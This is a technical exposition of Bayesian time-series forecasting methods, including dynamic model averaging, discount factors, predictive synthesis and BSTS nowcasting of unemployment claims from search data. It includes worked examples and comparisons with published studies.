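Dynamic model averaging runs a filter for each regression and weights each forecast by that regression's probability. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler proposed the method in 2010 for a cold rolling mill, which presses metal into thinner sheets. Koop and Korobilis applied it to inflation.

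A full treatment would specify the probability of switching from each model to every other. With 16,384 models, that means 268 million probabilities, far more than 196 observations could inform. Raftery and colleagues replace them with a single power. Before each new observation, the probability π_k of model k becomes

π_k^δ_M / Σ_l π_l^δ_M,

where δ_M is a discount factor for models, slightly below 1. The power moves the probabilities closer together, because the best model may have changed since the last observation. Bayes' rule then updates the probabilities, as in the multi-process model for the Nile, using each model's predictive likelihood (the density it gave to the new observation).

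Suppose model A uses unemployment and model B uses the survey of expected inflation. Both forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, δ_M is 0.95 and inflation turns out to be 3.1%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the last quarter | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Raised to the power 0.95 | 0.809 | 0.217 |
| Rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Forecast | 2.4% | 3.0% |
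| Density at 3.1% | 0.299 | 0.782 |
| Probability × density | 0.236 | 0.165 |
| New probability | 0.588 | 0.412 |

Before the outcome is known, the combined forecast is 0.789 × 2.4 + 0.211 × 3.0 = 2.53%. Its variance is 0.31, compared with 0.25 for each model alone, because the two models' forecasts differ.

Ordinary Bayesian averaging, which sets δ_M to 1, would have given new probabilities of 0.605 and 0.395, so discounting matters little in one quarter. Over many quarters it matters a great deal. If L_t is the logarithm of the odds of A against B, the two steps combine into

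L_t = δ_M L_{t-1} + log(density under A / density under B).

Suppose A has outscored B by an average of 0.2 log points a quarter for 25 years. Under ordinary averaging, the log odds in favor of A are 20, or nearly 500 million to one. With δ_M = 0.95, they level off at 0.2/(1 − 0.95) = 4, or about 55 to one. If B then outscores A by 0.96 a quarter, as in the table, B becomes the more probable model after 4 quarters with discounting and 21 without.

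If the computer rounds a model's probability to zero, no later evidence can raise it again, so Raftery and colleagues add a tiny constant to every probability. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series*, point out that many later papers omit this constant, although it can strongly affect how the models' weights change over time.

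### How much the averaging helped

Koop and Korobilis scored forecasts from 1970 on, each made with the data available at the time, against the final revised figures. The table shows mean squared errors for the GDP deflator, divided by those of a random walk forecast, which assumes that inflation stays at its latest value. Where the table gives one factor for averaging or selection, that factor applies to both coefficients and models.

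| Forecaster | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic averaging, factors 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Dynamic averaging, factors 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Most probable model only, factors 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary averaging, factors 1 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Drifting regression on two lags only, δ = 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Drifting regression with all predictors, δ = 0.99 | 1.48 | 1.09 | 0.79 |
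| Least squares with all predictors, last 10 years | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

The drifting regression with all predictors did worst at every horizon, and one quarter ahead its error was nearly twice that of dynamic averaging. This is more than the long-run formula implies, probably because the test began when only about 40 quarters of data were available to estimate 17 coefficients. Averaging avoided the problem by favouring small models. One quarter ahead, the average number of predictors in use stayed between zero and three.

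Dynamic averaging had a smaller advantage over other simple methods. Least squares over a ten-year window, which uses no probabilities, beat dynamic averaging with forgetting factors of 0.99 when forecasting eight quarters ahead and nearly matched it at four. One quarter ahead, a standard simulation method for averaging regressions with constant coefficients had a slightly lower error than dynamic averaging for the GDP deflator (0.76) but a higher one for the PCE deflator.

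Always using the most probable model gave the best log scores in the study. For the GDP deflator one quarter ahead, its total log score was −37.0 with factors of 0.95, compared with −59.0 for averaging with the same factors and −45.6 for averaging with factors of 0.99. Koop and Korobilis suggest that selection adapts faster and gives the other models zero weight. Still, a gain of 22 log points from using only one of 16,384 models is surprisingly large, and their other comparisons do not explain it.

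The probabilities also show which predictors mattered when. The Treasury bill rate was useful in the 1970s, but its probability fell sharply around 1980. The survey of expected inflation was a poor predictor early on but became the dominant one after the mid-1980s. Unemployment, the original Phillips curve variable, mattered little one quarter ahead and somewhat more at longer horizons.

The staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, produce their own forecasts, known as the Greenbook forecasts. For the GDP deflator up to about 2004, the mean absolute error of their one-quarter-ahead forecasts was 0.91 times that of a random walk, compared with 0.80 for dynamic averaging with factors of 0.99 and 0.77 with factors of 0.95. Four quarters ahead, the staff's ratio was 0.84, better than averaging with factors of 0.99 (0.94) and about equal to averaging with factors of 0.95 (0.83).

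### When the noise changes too

A model with constant observation variance would have given forecast intervals that were too narrow in the 1970s or too wide in the 1990s. Koop and Korobilis estimate the variance with an exponentially weighted average of squared errors, in which each new estimate is 0.98 times the old one plus 0.02 times the latest squared error. They treat this estimate as exact, so their forecast distribution is normal.

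The Bayesian version also allows for uncertainty about the variance. In the rainfall case, the precision φ = 1/V had a gamma distribution with shape α_t and rate β_t. To let V change, the forecaster multiplies both parameters by a variance discount factor δ_V before adding the new information:

α_t = δ_V α_{t-1} + 1/2 and β_t = δ_V β_{t-1} + e_t²/(2q_t).

Multiplying both parameters by δ_V leaves the estimate S = β/α unchanged but increases the variance of φ by a factor of 1/δ_V. Woitschig and West (2026), in *Bayesian Dynamic Modeling of Realized Volatility in Financial Asset Price Forecasting*, give the evolution equation behind this rule. Each precision is the previous one times γ_t/δ_V, where γ_t is a random number between 0 and 1 with mean δ_V. If γ_t has a suitable beta distribution, the new precision again has a gamma distribution with these parameters.

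The degrees of freedom, 2α_t, level off at 1/(1 − δ_V) instead of growing indefinitely. With δ_V = 0.95 the limit is 20, so the forecast distribution keeps the heavier tails of a t distribution however long the series is. An error of three forecast standard deviations then multiplies the estimated variance by (19 + 9)/20 = 1.4. The same error would multiply it by only 1.08 after 100 observations without discounting.

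A squared error is a noisy measure of variance, since even a volatile period produces some small errors. For daily prices, Woitschig and West therefore add a second measurement, realized volatility, which measures how much a price moved within the day. Their version needs only the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices. If a fund opens at 100, reaches 102, falls to 99 and closes at 101, it has gained 1% since the opening, but its realized standard deviation is 2.0%.

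In the model, the realized variance z_t equals the true variance times a gamma-distributed error with mean 1. The error's precision depends on a parameter a, and the update remains exact. Each z_t adds a to the degrees of freedom, and each price adds 1. Training data suggested a = 2.75, so the day's range carries almost three times as much information about volatility as the price change.

Suppose the estimated standard deviation was 1% and the fund then had the day described above. With δ_V = 0.875, the value Woitschig and West use, the estimate rises to about 1.13%. A model that used only the price change would have left the estimate near 1%, since the 1% move equalled the estimated standard deviation.

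The test used daily data on nine S&P 500 sector funds and the index itself. Training ended in 2009 and the test ran over 4,024 days to the end of 2025, with fixed discount factors. For all ten series, the model with realized volatility had a higher total log score on the observed prices than the standard DLM. Its lead kept growing, and for the utilities fund it jumped in early 2020, at the start of the pandemic. An extended version lets the same day's volatility affect the expected price, so a forecaster has to simulate that volatility first. It scored somewhat higher again, mostly because its forecast distributions were sharper rather than because its point forecasts were better. The benchmark was a DLM of the same family, so the results don't show how the method compares with other volatility models.

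### Combining forecasts by a dynamic regression

Model averaging assigns each model a probability, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. If every model forecasts too high, no such average can be right. McAlinn and West (2017), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, instead treat the models' forecast distributions as data for another DLM:

Y_t = θ_{0,t} + θ_{1,t}x_{1,t} + … + θ_{J,t}x_{J,t} + ν_t.

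Here x_{j,t} is an unobserved value drawn from the forecast distribution of model j. The weights θ_{j,t} follow random walks and can take any value, and the intercept corrects a bias that the models share.

If the weights are known, the variance of the combined forecast is v + Σθ_j²H_j, where v is the variance of ν_t and H_j is the forecast variance of model j. In the earlier example, the forecasts of models A and B were 2.4% and 3.0%, each with a variance of 0.25. With an intercept of −0.2, weights of 0.5 and 0.6 and v = 0.04, the combined forecast is 2.8% with a variance of 0.19. This variance is smaller than that of either model and the 0.31 from model averaging.

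Because the x values are unobserved, estimation requires simulation. The algorithm draws the x values, runs the usual DLM filter treating them as known predictors, draws new x values given the weights and the outcomes, and repeats. McAlinn and West rerun it from the start every quarter.

They combine four DLMs for annual US inflation. Two use only past inflation, with one or three lags. The other two add interest rates and unemployment, again with one or three lags. All four use discount factors of 0.99 for the coefficients and 0.95 for the variance. They run the models from 1961 and the synthesis from 1977, and test the forecasts on the 100 quarters from 1990 to 2014. They fit one version of the synthesis to the models' one-quarter-ahead forecasts and another to their four-quarter-ahead forecasts, so the second version's weights and variance reflect how the models perform four quarters ahead.

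| Forecaster | Squared error, 1 quarter | Squared error, 4 quarters | Log score, 1 quarter | Log score, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lags of all variables | 0.060 | 0.416 | −8.6 | −97.8 |
| Ordinary Bayesian averaging | 0.062 | 0.488 | −9.0 | −100.3 |
| Equal weights | 0.058 | 0.428 | −8.8 | −80.5 |
| Synthesis for 1 quarter | 0.051 | 0.400 | 0 | −166.0 |
| Synthesis for 4 quarters | – | 0.369 | – | 0 |

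Each log score is a total relative to the synthesis built for the same horizon. Squared error was 21% higher with ordinary averaging than with synthesis one quarter ahead, and 32% higher four quarters ahead. Equal weights beat ordinary averaging on every measure. By 1990, Bayes' rule had put nearly all the weight on the model with three lags of inflation, and that model did poorly during the financial crisis.

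The gap four quarters ahead is 100 log points. If both methods had issued normal forecasts with the right variance, a 32% difference in squared error would produce a gap of only about 14 log points over 100 quarters, so most of the gap must come from the spread of the forecasts. The four models gave intervals that were too narrow a year ahead, and the four-quarter synthesis learned to widen them. The one-quarter synthesis, simulated forward, did not, and it scored worse than any of the models it combined.

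The comparison leaves out dynamic model averaging, which would not have settled so firmly on one model. It also uses revised data, not the figures available at each date. Synthesis seems best suited to a handful of models because it needs a weight for each, while discounted averaging can handle thousands. Bernaciak and Griffin's discounting method outperformed rivals on exchange rates, with 32 to 2,048 forecasts per period, but their example with four inflation models mainly showed the method's limits.

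### Synthesis for the tails

A central bank may care most about the chance that inflation ends up far from its target. Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk*, apply synthesis to one quantile at a time. They replace the normal noise in the combining regression with an asymmetric Laplace distribution, whose logarithm penalizes errors on the two sides differently. For the 90% quantile, the penalty for an outcome one point above the forecast is nine times the penalty for an outcome one point below, so the best forecast has 90% of outcomes below it.

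The four component models forecast quantiles of US consumer price inflation using past inflation, long-term expectations, the unemployment gap and import prices. The Laplace noise is normal conditional on one extra random variable per quarter, so the usual filter still works inside the simulation. The discount factors for the weights and the scale are both 0.9, to let the weights adapt quickly.

The test covers only 23 quarters, from 2014 to 2019. One quarter ahead, the synthesis had the lowest (best) score for the whole distribution and for the upper tail during most of the test. In the lower tail, it ended about level with three of its component models. Four quarters ahead, it scored best on all three measures in the second half of the test. US inflation was calm in these years, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method forecasts the large surprises that tail forecasts are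 meant to capture. Each quantile has its own regression, so the method can forecast a 90% quantile that is lower than the 85% quantile.

### Does the best discount factor depend on the horizon?

McAlinn and West warn that too low a discount factor may slightly improve short-term forecasts but perform quite badly at longer horizons. For the synthesis weights, they set it to 0.95 when forecasting one quarter ahead and 0.99 when forecasting four quarters ahead. Their results do not test the warning, because they do not report results for other values and the two syntheses differ in more than the discount factor.

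A low discount factor makes coefficient estimates noisier, which harms forecasts more at longer horizons when a model forecasts several steps ahead by feeding its own forecasts back in. Suppose inflation's distance from its mean is multiplied by 0.9 each quarter, apart from new shocks, but the model estimates 0.95. The coefficient error makes the forecast wrong by 0.05 times the present distance one quarter ahead, and by 0.95⁴ − 0.9⁴ = 0.158 times that distance four quarters ahead. The squared error from the coefficient therefore grows tenfold, while the variance from new shocks only triples.

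Koop and Korobilis found the opposite. The table shows how the squared error of the averaged forecasts changed when they lowered one or both factors from 0.99 to 0.95.

| Index and factor lowered | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP deflator, coefficients | +3% | −7% | −11% |
| GDP deflator, models | −2% | −4% | −8% |
| GDP deflator, both | +2% | −8% | −16% |
| PCE deflator, coefficients | +11% | −9% | −11% |
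| PCE deflator, models | −2% | −8% | −12% |
| PCE deflator, both | +8% | −11% | −19% |

Faster forgetting of the coefficients made point forecasts worse one quarter ahead but better one and two years ahead. Lowering only the coefficients' forgetting factor had the same effect on log scores. Lowering both forgetting factors worsened the log scores one year ahead, even though it improved the point forecasts.

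Two differences may explain the conflict. Koop and Korobilis use a separate regression for each horizon, so an error in a coefficient does not compound. Their test also includes the rise and fall of inflation in the 1970s and 1980s, when long memory worsened forecasts, whereas the synthesis test starts in 1990.

More recent data support McAlinn and West's caution in a different way. Hill and Rodrigues (2022), in *Forgetting Approaches to Improve Forecasting*, test schemes that forget faster after a large forecast error. For US consumer price inflation from late 2000 to 2019, two such schemes were about as accurate as the best fixed forgetting factor one quarter ahead, but their squared errors were 16 to 24% higher four quarters ahead. Hill and Rodrigues conclude that the large errors were mostly noise rather than signs that the coefficients had changed. The paper is inconsistent about which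 fixed factor was best four quarters ahead, giving 0.95 in the text and 0.99 under the table.

Longer horizons thus do not always need higher discount factors, so the forecaster has to score each candidate value at the horizon that matters. This takes a lot of computation for dynamic averaging, because five candidates for each of the two factors require 25 runs over all 16,384 models.

Forecasters can also average over the discount factors. According to Hill and Rodrigues, Dangl and Halling did this in 2012 by entering each regression several times with different factors and weighting the versions by their probabilities. Bernaciak and Griffin average over δ_M in layers. They first run dynamic averaging with several values of δ_M, then apply the same discounted scoring to the resulting averages. The effective memory therefore shortens when fast adaptation has recently performed well and lengthens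 when it has not.

These probabilities usually rest on one-step forecasts, which creates the problem West described for whole models. In *Adaptive Variable Selection for Sequential Prediction in Multivariate Dynamic Models*, Lavine, Lindon and West (2020) replace the predictive likelihood with a score that measures how well a model meets the actual forecasting goal. A model's probability is then proportional to its prior probability times exp(τs), where s is its score so far and τ sets how strongly the score counts. For example, the score could be the log density of the four-quarter forecasts. With one-step log densities and τ = 1, the formula reduces to ordinary Bayesian averaging.

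### One discount factor or a separate scale for each coefficient

A single discount factor gives a poorly estimated coefficient a large evolution variance, whether or not the coefficient changes over time. Shrinkage priors, such as the horseshoe used for the Nile data, instead give each coefficient its own scale for its changes. The regression model in Cho and colleagues' package uses this approach.

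The argument for shrinkage is strongest when only a few of many coefficients move. If only the coefficient on the Treasury bill rate changed around 1980, a shrinkage prior could let it jump and hold the others still. With a common discount factor, following that jump means loosening all 17 coefficients, with the drawback shown in the first table. Component discounting helps only if the forecaster knows in advance which coefficients will move.

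Shrinkage requires much more computation. Cho and colleagues explain that when a scale is close to zero, the change it governs can take only a tiny range of values, which widens sharply as the scale grows. General-purpose samplers handle this funnel shape poorly, and it recurs at every date, so the package uses its own algorithms. Shrinkage also involves inferring many scales from few observations. The 87 Lake Superior observations were barely enough to determine one evolution variance, so with about 200 quarters of inflation data, the prior still strongly influences the 17 sets of scales.

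Discounting has exact updates and one parameter to tune, and it doesn't require refitting past data. Dynamic model averaging also weakens the case for shrinkage, since it can drop a predictor within a quarter or two by moving probability to models without it. This ability matters in Koop and Korobilis's results, where the drifting regression with all predictors had nearly twice the squared error of dynamic model averaging one quarter ahead. But that regression had no shrinkage prior, so its poor result is evidence against using a common discount factor in a large regression, not against shrinkage.

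Hill and Rodrigues test compromises that keep the exact updates but limit how much the variance can grow. The most successful, stabilized linear forgetting, replaces division by δ with

R_t = μC_{t-1} + G*,

where μ is slightly below 1 and G* is a fixed matrix. (They write G, but G already stands for the evolution matrix.) Like a constant W, G* adds the same amount each quarter, while μ pulls the variance down. Without new information, the variance therefore approaches G*/(1 − μ) instead of growing without limit, as it did for the supermarket's silent promotions. The forecaster can also make the entries of G* larger for coefficients that are likely to move, which gives each coefficient its own rate of drift without any simulation.

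Hill and Rodrigues used both this method and fixed discount factors within dynamic averaging to forecast US consumer prices since late 2000. One quarter ahead, this method's squared error was 11 to 12% lower than that of the best fixed factor. Four quarters ahead, the difference ranged from 4% lower to 1% higher and was not statistically significant. In a simulation where a coefficient jumped and one predictor became much less variable halfway through, a fixed factor of 0.8 produced coefficient estimates twice as widely spread as this method's, but the forecast errors were equal.

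The inflation test compared the method with the fixed factor that had the lowest error on the test data, which made for a demanding benchmark. However, Hill and Rodrigues say that tuning usually takes some trial and error, and a forecaster has more to tune with G* than with a single δ. On monthly S&P 500 returns, where the best fixed factor one month ahead was 1, the method's gains at that horizon were at most about 3% and not significant.

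## Weekly unemployment claims and search data: estimating the drift instead of discounting

The most useful predictors of weekly unemployment claims come from the same week as the claims, whereas the inflation forecasters knew their predictors at the start of the period they were forecasting. Initial claims are the number of people who apply for unemployment benefits in a week, and governments and investors watch them for early signs of recession. The week ends on Saturday, and the US Department of Labor publishes the number the following Thursday. Google reports almost immediately how often people searched for phrases such as "unemployment office".

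Scott and Varian (2013), in *Predicting the Present with Bayesian Structural Time Series*, use these searches to estimate the week's claims as soon as the week closes. Economists call this nowcasting, because the forecaster predicts something that has already happened. Steven Scott wrote the bsts package mentioned in the gas case, and Hal Varian was Google's chief economist. Their Bayesian structural time series model (BSTS) is a DLM with a regression on many predictors:

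Y_t = μ_t + s_t + β'x_t + ν_t.

The level μ_t follows a local linear trend, s_t is a yearly pattern of 52 weekly effects under the sum-to-zero rule, and x_t holds the popularity of each search query in week t. The data cover about 450 weeks, starting in January 2004, when Google's records begin. Since 52 weeks make only 364 days, the yearly pattern shifts by about 11 days against the calendar over this period, a shift Scott considers unimportant.

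Unlike the earlier DLMs, this model keeps the coefficients β constant over time and uses no discount factors. A simulation estimates V and the evolution variances of the level, slope and season.

### Choosing among a hundred queries

Google Correlate, which Google has since closed, returned the search queries whose popularity most closely tracked any series a user supplied. Scott and Varian took the top 100 for the claims series. Many of these queries overlap, and an ordinary regression on all 100 would give erratic coefficients.

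A spike-and-slab prior handles this by giving each coefficient some probability, called the spike, of being exactly zero. If the forecaster expects about 3 of the 100 queries to matter, each has a prior probability of 0.03 of entering the regression. The slab is a wide normal distribution, centred on zero, for the coefficients that do enter. By default, it carries as much information as one week of data.

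The data then update the probability of inclusion. For a single query with known noise variance, the Bayes factor in favour of including it is

exp{½z²n/(n + 1)} / √(n + 1),

where n is the number of weeks and z is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. The numerator rewards a better fit. The denominator is the cost of the wide slab, which puts most of its probability on coefficients that the data rule out. With n = 450 and a prior probability of 0.03, the results are as follows.

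| z | Probability of inclusion |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 5 | 99.7% |

Here, a coefficient two standard errors from zero lowers the probability of inclusion from 3% to 1%, even though it would pass the usual significance test. This strictness helps with 100 candidates, because several will reach z = 2 by chance.

Only five queries had a probability of inclusion above 0.1.

| Query | Probability of inclusion | Factor by which the data raised the odds |
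|---|---|---|
| unemployment office | about 1 | very large |
| filing for unemployment | 0.94 | 507 |
| idaho unemployment | 0.47 | 29 |
| sirius internet radio | 0.14 | 5 |
| sirius internet | 0.11 | 4 |

Sirius is a satellite radio company, so searches for it probably rose and fell with claims by coincidence. Each round of the simulation uses its own set of queries, and the forecast averages over the rounds, so such a query does not have to be kept or dropped outright. The query "sirius internet radio" is used in about one round in seven.

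Unlike ranking by correlation, this way of selecting queries requires each one to explain something that the trend and season do not. Scott and Varian (2015) show the difference in *Bayesian Variable Selection for Nowcasting Economic Time Series*, using monthly background checks on American gun buyers. The ten queries most correlated with the checks included "bread" and "baking", because the hunting season starts around Thanksgiving in many states. "Gun stores" ranked 36th, but it was by far the best predictor once the model had a trend and a season.

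### How much the searches helped

Scott and Varian plot the running total of one-week-ahead absolute errors with and without search data, but give no percentage gain. In ordinary years the search data made little difference. In the recession of 2008 and 2009, the model without it accumulated errors much faster, while the model with it accumulated them at about the same rate as before. Scott repeated the comparison with ten queries. Raising the expected number of queries from one to five let more queries into the regression but did not improve accuracy.

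These comparisons involve hindsight, because the simulation estimated the coefficients from the whole series, including the recession, and Google Correlate had picked the queries for matching that series. The plots therefore show that searches can account for the jump in claims, but not that a forecaster in 2008 would have known which searches to use. In an out-of-sample test of an earlier Google model that did not use BSTS, adding search data to the past values of the series cut the mean absolute error by about 16% one week ahead, according to Google Research's *Predicting Initial Claims for Unemployment Benefits*.

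Niesert, Oorschot and colleagues (2019), in *Can Google Search Data Help Predict Macroeconomic Series?*, tested BSTS by nowcasting monthly unemployment, consumer prices and consumer confidence in five countries from September 2012 to December 2016. To avoid hindsight, they drew up a new list of queries each January using only past data. Compared with the same model without search data, adding it lowered the mean absolute error for US unemployment by 1 to 4% but raised the error for German unemployment by 6 to 7%. Search data did not consistently improve nowcasts of prices or confidence in any country.

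The quality of the queries helps explain the difference. Niesert and colleagues called a query spurious if its correlation with the target fell by more than half after the period used to select it. Of the 89 US queries, 77 were spurious for consumer prices, 48 for confidence, and only one, "spider solitaire", for unemployment. People know whether they have lost their job and search accordingly, but few know this month's inflation rate. The test period contained no recession, so the gains may understate what searches add during one, when they matter most.

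### Drawing the whole state path

Given the variances and the regression coefficients, the filter gives the distribution of the trend and season. Estimating the variances and coefficients would be easy if the forecaster knew the trend and season in every week. The simulation alternates between these two problems, and each round has three steps.

**1. Draw the state path.** The standard method is forward filtering and backward sampling. The forward pass runs the usual updating formulas to the last week T and stores every m_t and C_t. The backward pass draws the last state from a normal distribution with mean m_T and variance C_T, then works back one week at a time. Once next week's state θ_{t+1} is known, later data add nothing about θ_t. The covariance of the two states given the data up to week t is C_tG', and the variance of θ_{t+1} is R_{t+1}. The rule for joint normal distributions that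 produced the gain now gives

θ_t ~ N(m_t + B_t(θ_{t+1} − a_{t+1}), C_t − B_tR_{t+1}B_t'), with B_t = C_tG'R_{t+1}⁻¹.

For a local level with m_t = 10, C_t = 1 and W = 0.25, R_{t+1} is 1.25 and B_t is 0.8. If the sampled level for next week is 10.5, this week's level has mean 10.4 and variance 0.2.

Drawing each week separately from its smoothed distribution would give plausible levels, but the changes between weeks would be too large, and the next step would overestimate W. The whole path therefore has to be drawn jointly.

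Scott and Varian use a faster equivalent by Durbin and Koopman. It simulates an artificial series along with its states, then subtracts the smoothed estimate of those states from their true values. The differences have mean zero and the right variance, so adding them to the smoothed estimate from the real data gives a valid draw of the state path.

**2. Draw the evolution variances.** Given a path, the shocks ω_t are known numbers. If the prior for 1/W is a gamma distribution with shape d/2 and rate S/2, the new distribution is a gamma with

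shape (d + n − 1)/2 and rate (S + Σω_t²)/2.

The prior has the same effect as observing d extra shocks whose squares add up to S. The level, slope and season each have their own variance, and each variance is drawn separately.

**3. Draw the regression and V.** Subtracting the trend and season from the claims leaves an ordinary regression on the queries. The simulation goes through the queries one by one, drawing whether each is included given the others, and then draws V and the coefficients. The matrices involve only the included queries, usually a handful, so even a hundred candidates take little computation.

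Each of the many rounds yields a complete set of parameters and a forecast, and together the forecasts approximate the forecast distribution. In Scott's 2017 example, 1,000 rounds of the model with trend and seasonality took about 20 seconds.

The Lake Superior series shows why the path has to be drawn repeatedly. If we knew the path of yearly levels, its 86 shocks would determine W to within about 15%. The actual standard error was 85% of the estimate, so nearly all the uncertainty about W comes from not knowing the path. Successive rounds also resemble each other, because a smooth path leads to a small W, which leads to another smooth path. A thousand rounds can therefore contain much less information than a thousand independent draws.

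### Estimated against discounted drift

| | Discounting | Estimating by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the data | State and V | State, V, each evolution variance, choice of predictors |
| Chosen in advance | A discount factor per component | A prior for each variance |
| Assumed constant | The share of information lost at each step | The typical size of the shocks |
| Work for each new observation | One short update | A complete rerun |
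| Uncertainty about W | Left out of the forecast | Included in the forecast |
| Short series | Forecasts from the first few observations | Results depend heavily on the priors |

For some users, the choice of method depends on how long a rerun takes. Twenty seconds a week is negligible for one national series. But a store forecasting 10,000 products every day would need 56 hours of computing a day on one processor, compared with 6 minutes for the fastest method in the supermarket case. A forecaster can save time by keeping the draws of the variances and coefficients, running a filter for each draw as new data arrive, and repeating the full simulation only occasionally.

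Including the uncertainty about W matters most at long horizons, where the slope's evolution variance contributes most of the forecast variance, as in the gas case. Averaging over rounds with different variances gives a forecast distribution with heavier tails than any single value of W would.

Estimating W still assumes that the pace of change is constant, so a single break can inflate the estimate for the entire series, as it did for the Nile. In the claims model, the search queries explain much of the jump in the recession, so the trend does not need a large variance to follow it.

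A short series contains little information about how fast the seasonal pattern changes. In 450 weeks, any given week of the year occurs only eight or nine times. Some economic series are much longer than Google's records, such as unemployment claims, which go back to 1967. For these, Scott and Varian suggest first fitting the model without searches to the long series, then using the resulting distributions of the variances as priors for the short one.

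The usual prior for expressing complete ignorance about a variance, proportional to 1/W, makes matters worse. It puts infinite weight on values close to zero, and the data can never rule out W = 0, so no valid posterior exists. A forecaster who estimates W therefore has to assume something about its size, much as one who discounts has to pick δ.

δ is also hard to choose for weekly data, because a ten-year memory for the yearly pattern requires a seasonal factor of about 0.998. Estimating the drift at least lets the data correct a poor starting guess.

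### What happens when searches change their meaning

The relation between searches and claims can change because people phrase their searches differently or look for other things. BSTS can let the coefficients drift by moving them into the state vector, each with its own evolution variance, as in the supermarket regression. Spike-and-slab selection then no longer applies to them. Scott and Varian advise letting only a few coefficients drift, especially in short series. This also reduces computing time. With 100 drifting coefficients, the state would have 153 elements instead of about 54, and each pass would take about eight times as long because filtering time grows with the square of the number of elements.

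*Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM* (Yi, Ning and colleagues, 2021) provides a test over a longer period. The paper's own method, PRISM, separates the claims into a seasonal part and the rest, then regresses the current week's claims on the past year of both parts and on 25 search queries. A penalty sets weak coefficients to zero. Each week PRISM refits this regression to the last three years, giving each week 0.985 times the weight of the week after it, so its effective memory is about 60 weeks.

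They reran every method each week using the claims and search volumes available by then. The table shows the root mean squared error of each method's nowcasts divided by that of a naive forecast, which repeats the last published number. TBATS is a form of exponential smoothing that uses only past claims.

| Period | BSTS | PRISM | PRISM without searches | TBATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2016 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
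| 2017–2019 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 21 March – 4 April 2020 | 0.54 | 0.68 | – | 1.86 |
| 11–25 April 2020 | 0.84 | 0.26 | – | 0.43 |
| 4–18 July 2020 | 1.33 | 0.63 | – | 1.82 |

In the first decade, including the financial crisis, BSTS was more accurate than both methods that did not use search data. In the first three weeks of the pandemic, when claims rose by millions, it was the most accurate method in the table, but its error was still about 1.3 million claims. A model using only past claims could not have predicted the jump.

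From 2017 to 2019, BSTS was barely better than the naive forecast. Its fixed coefficients probably contributed, since PRISM's short memory lets it follow changes in how people search. But two methods without search data also beat BSTS in those years, which suggests its trend or seasonal component may also have been a problem. Yi and colleagues ran BSTS with its default settings but tuned PRISM for this series. They also took the list of 25 queries from Google in January 2018, so both search-based methods used some information that was not available in the earlier years. Interval coverage is available only for PRISM, so the comparison does not test the forecast distributions.

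However, *Probabilistic Forecasting of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Besher, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found that BSTS usually forecast better with fixed coefficients than with moving ones. The paper forecasts three monthly indices that measure uncertainty about climate policy from newspaper articles, using 60 economic indicators and a set of search terms. Fixed coefficients did better in 10 of 12 combinations of index and horizon. For the main US index two years ahead, the mean absolute error was 45 with fixed coefficients and 80 with moving ones.

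We would expect that result from the determinant argument in the gas case, given a state with more than 60 drifting coefficients and between 258 and 432 monthly observations. It is weak evidence about a model with two or three queries. Besher and colleagues also tested each horizon on a single stretch of months ending in June 2023, and they gave the version with drifting coefficients the trend and season that had worked best in the main model, which has fixed coefficients.

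The search data themselves have become less reliable. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, describe several problems with Google Trends, the public source of search volumes:

- Google computes the volumes from a random sample that it redraws daily, so the same request can give different numbers on different days.
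- It reports zero when too few people search for a phrase. In the flu-related data that Djorno and colleagues collected, the number of zeros rose by 40% at the start of 2024.
- It changes its methods. Volumes after a change in January 2022 are higher than before and not directly comparable.

A model with fixed coefficients would treat the 2022 change as a rise in unemployment. Scaling causes a further difficulty, which *Nowcasting with Google Trends* (Varian, 2022) lists among the limitations of the data. Google sets the highest value in the requested period to 100. If searches for "unemployment office" reach ten times their previous peak, a new download shrinks all earlier values to 10 or less. A coefficient estimated on the old scale would then give a tenth of the right effect. Yi and colleagues avoided this by using a single download for both fitting and forecasting each week.

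Djorno and colleagues forecast US flu hospitalizations with an ARIMA model. Adding raw search data made the forecasts worse. After they grouped similar queries, smoothed the volumes with past data only and removed trends, the search data improved accuracy by 58% nationally and 24% for individual states. Nobody has shown the same for unemployment claims, but the grouping could help there too, since many queries about unemployment are near-duplicates.

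A newer alternative is to let a language model read the news. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used four AI agents with web search to nowcast 16 US indicators every hour for six months. The best agent, based on GPT-5, tied with the consensus of professional economists on a score that weights each indicator by its effect on share prices. Several agents were competitive with the Chicago Federal Reserve's nowcast of the unemployment rate. The study does not cover weekly claims or include BSTS, and stronger models have since appeared. A DLM is also easier to test on past data. A forecaster can rerun it on 2008 using only the data available then, but a language model may have memorized the published figures, so Zhao and colleagues could test the agents only on numbers that had not yet come out.

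### Forecasting what would have happened

The same model can estimate the effect of an intervention, such as an advertising campaign. Google's R package CausalImpact fits a BSTS model to the period before the campaign, with other series as predictors, and forecasts what would have happened afterward without the campaign. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual series and this forecast, as in the supermarket promotions experiment. Scott and Varian describe using the method for website visits.

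The drift in the model limits how precise the estimate can be. Suppose a website's weekly visits have noise with a standard deviation of 5,000 and a level that moves by about 1,000 a week. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated average weekly effect, given these variances.

| Weeks since the campaign began | No control series | Control series that track the drift perfectly |
|---|---|---|
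| 4 | 3,600 | 2,500 |
| 12 | 3,300 | 1,400 |
| 52 | 4,800 | 700 |

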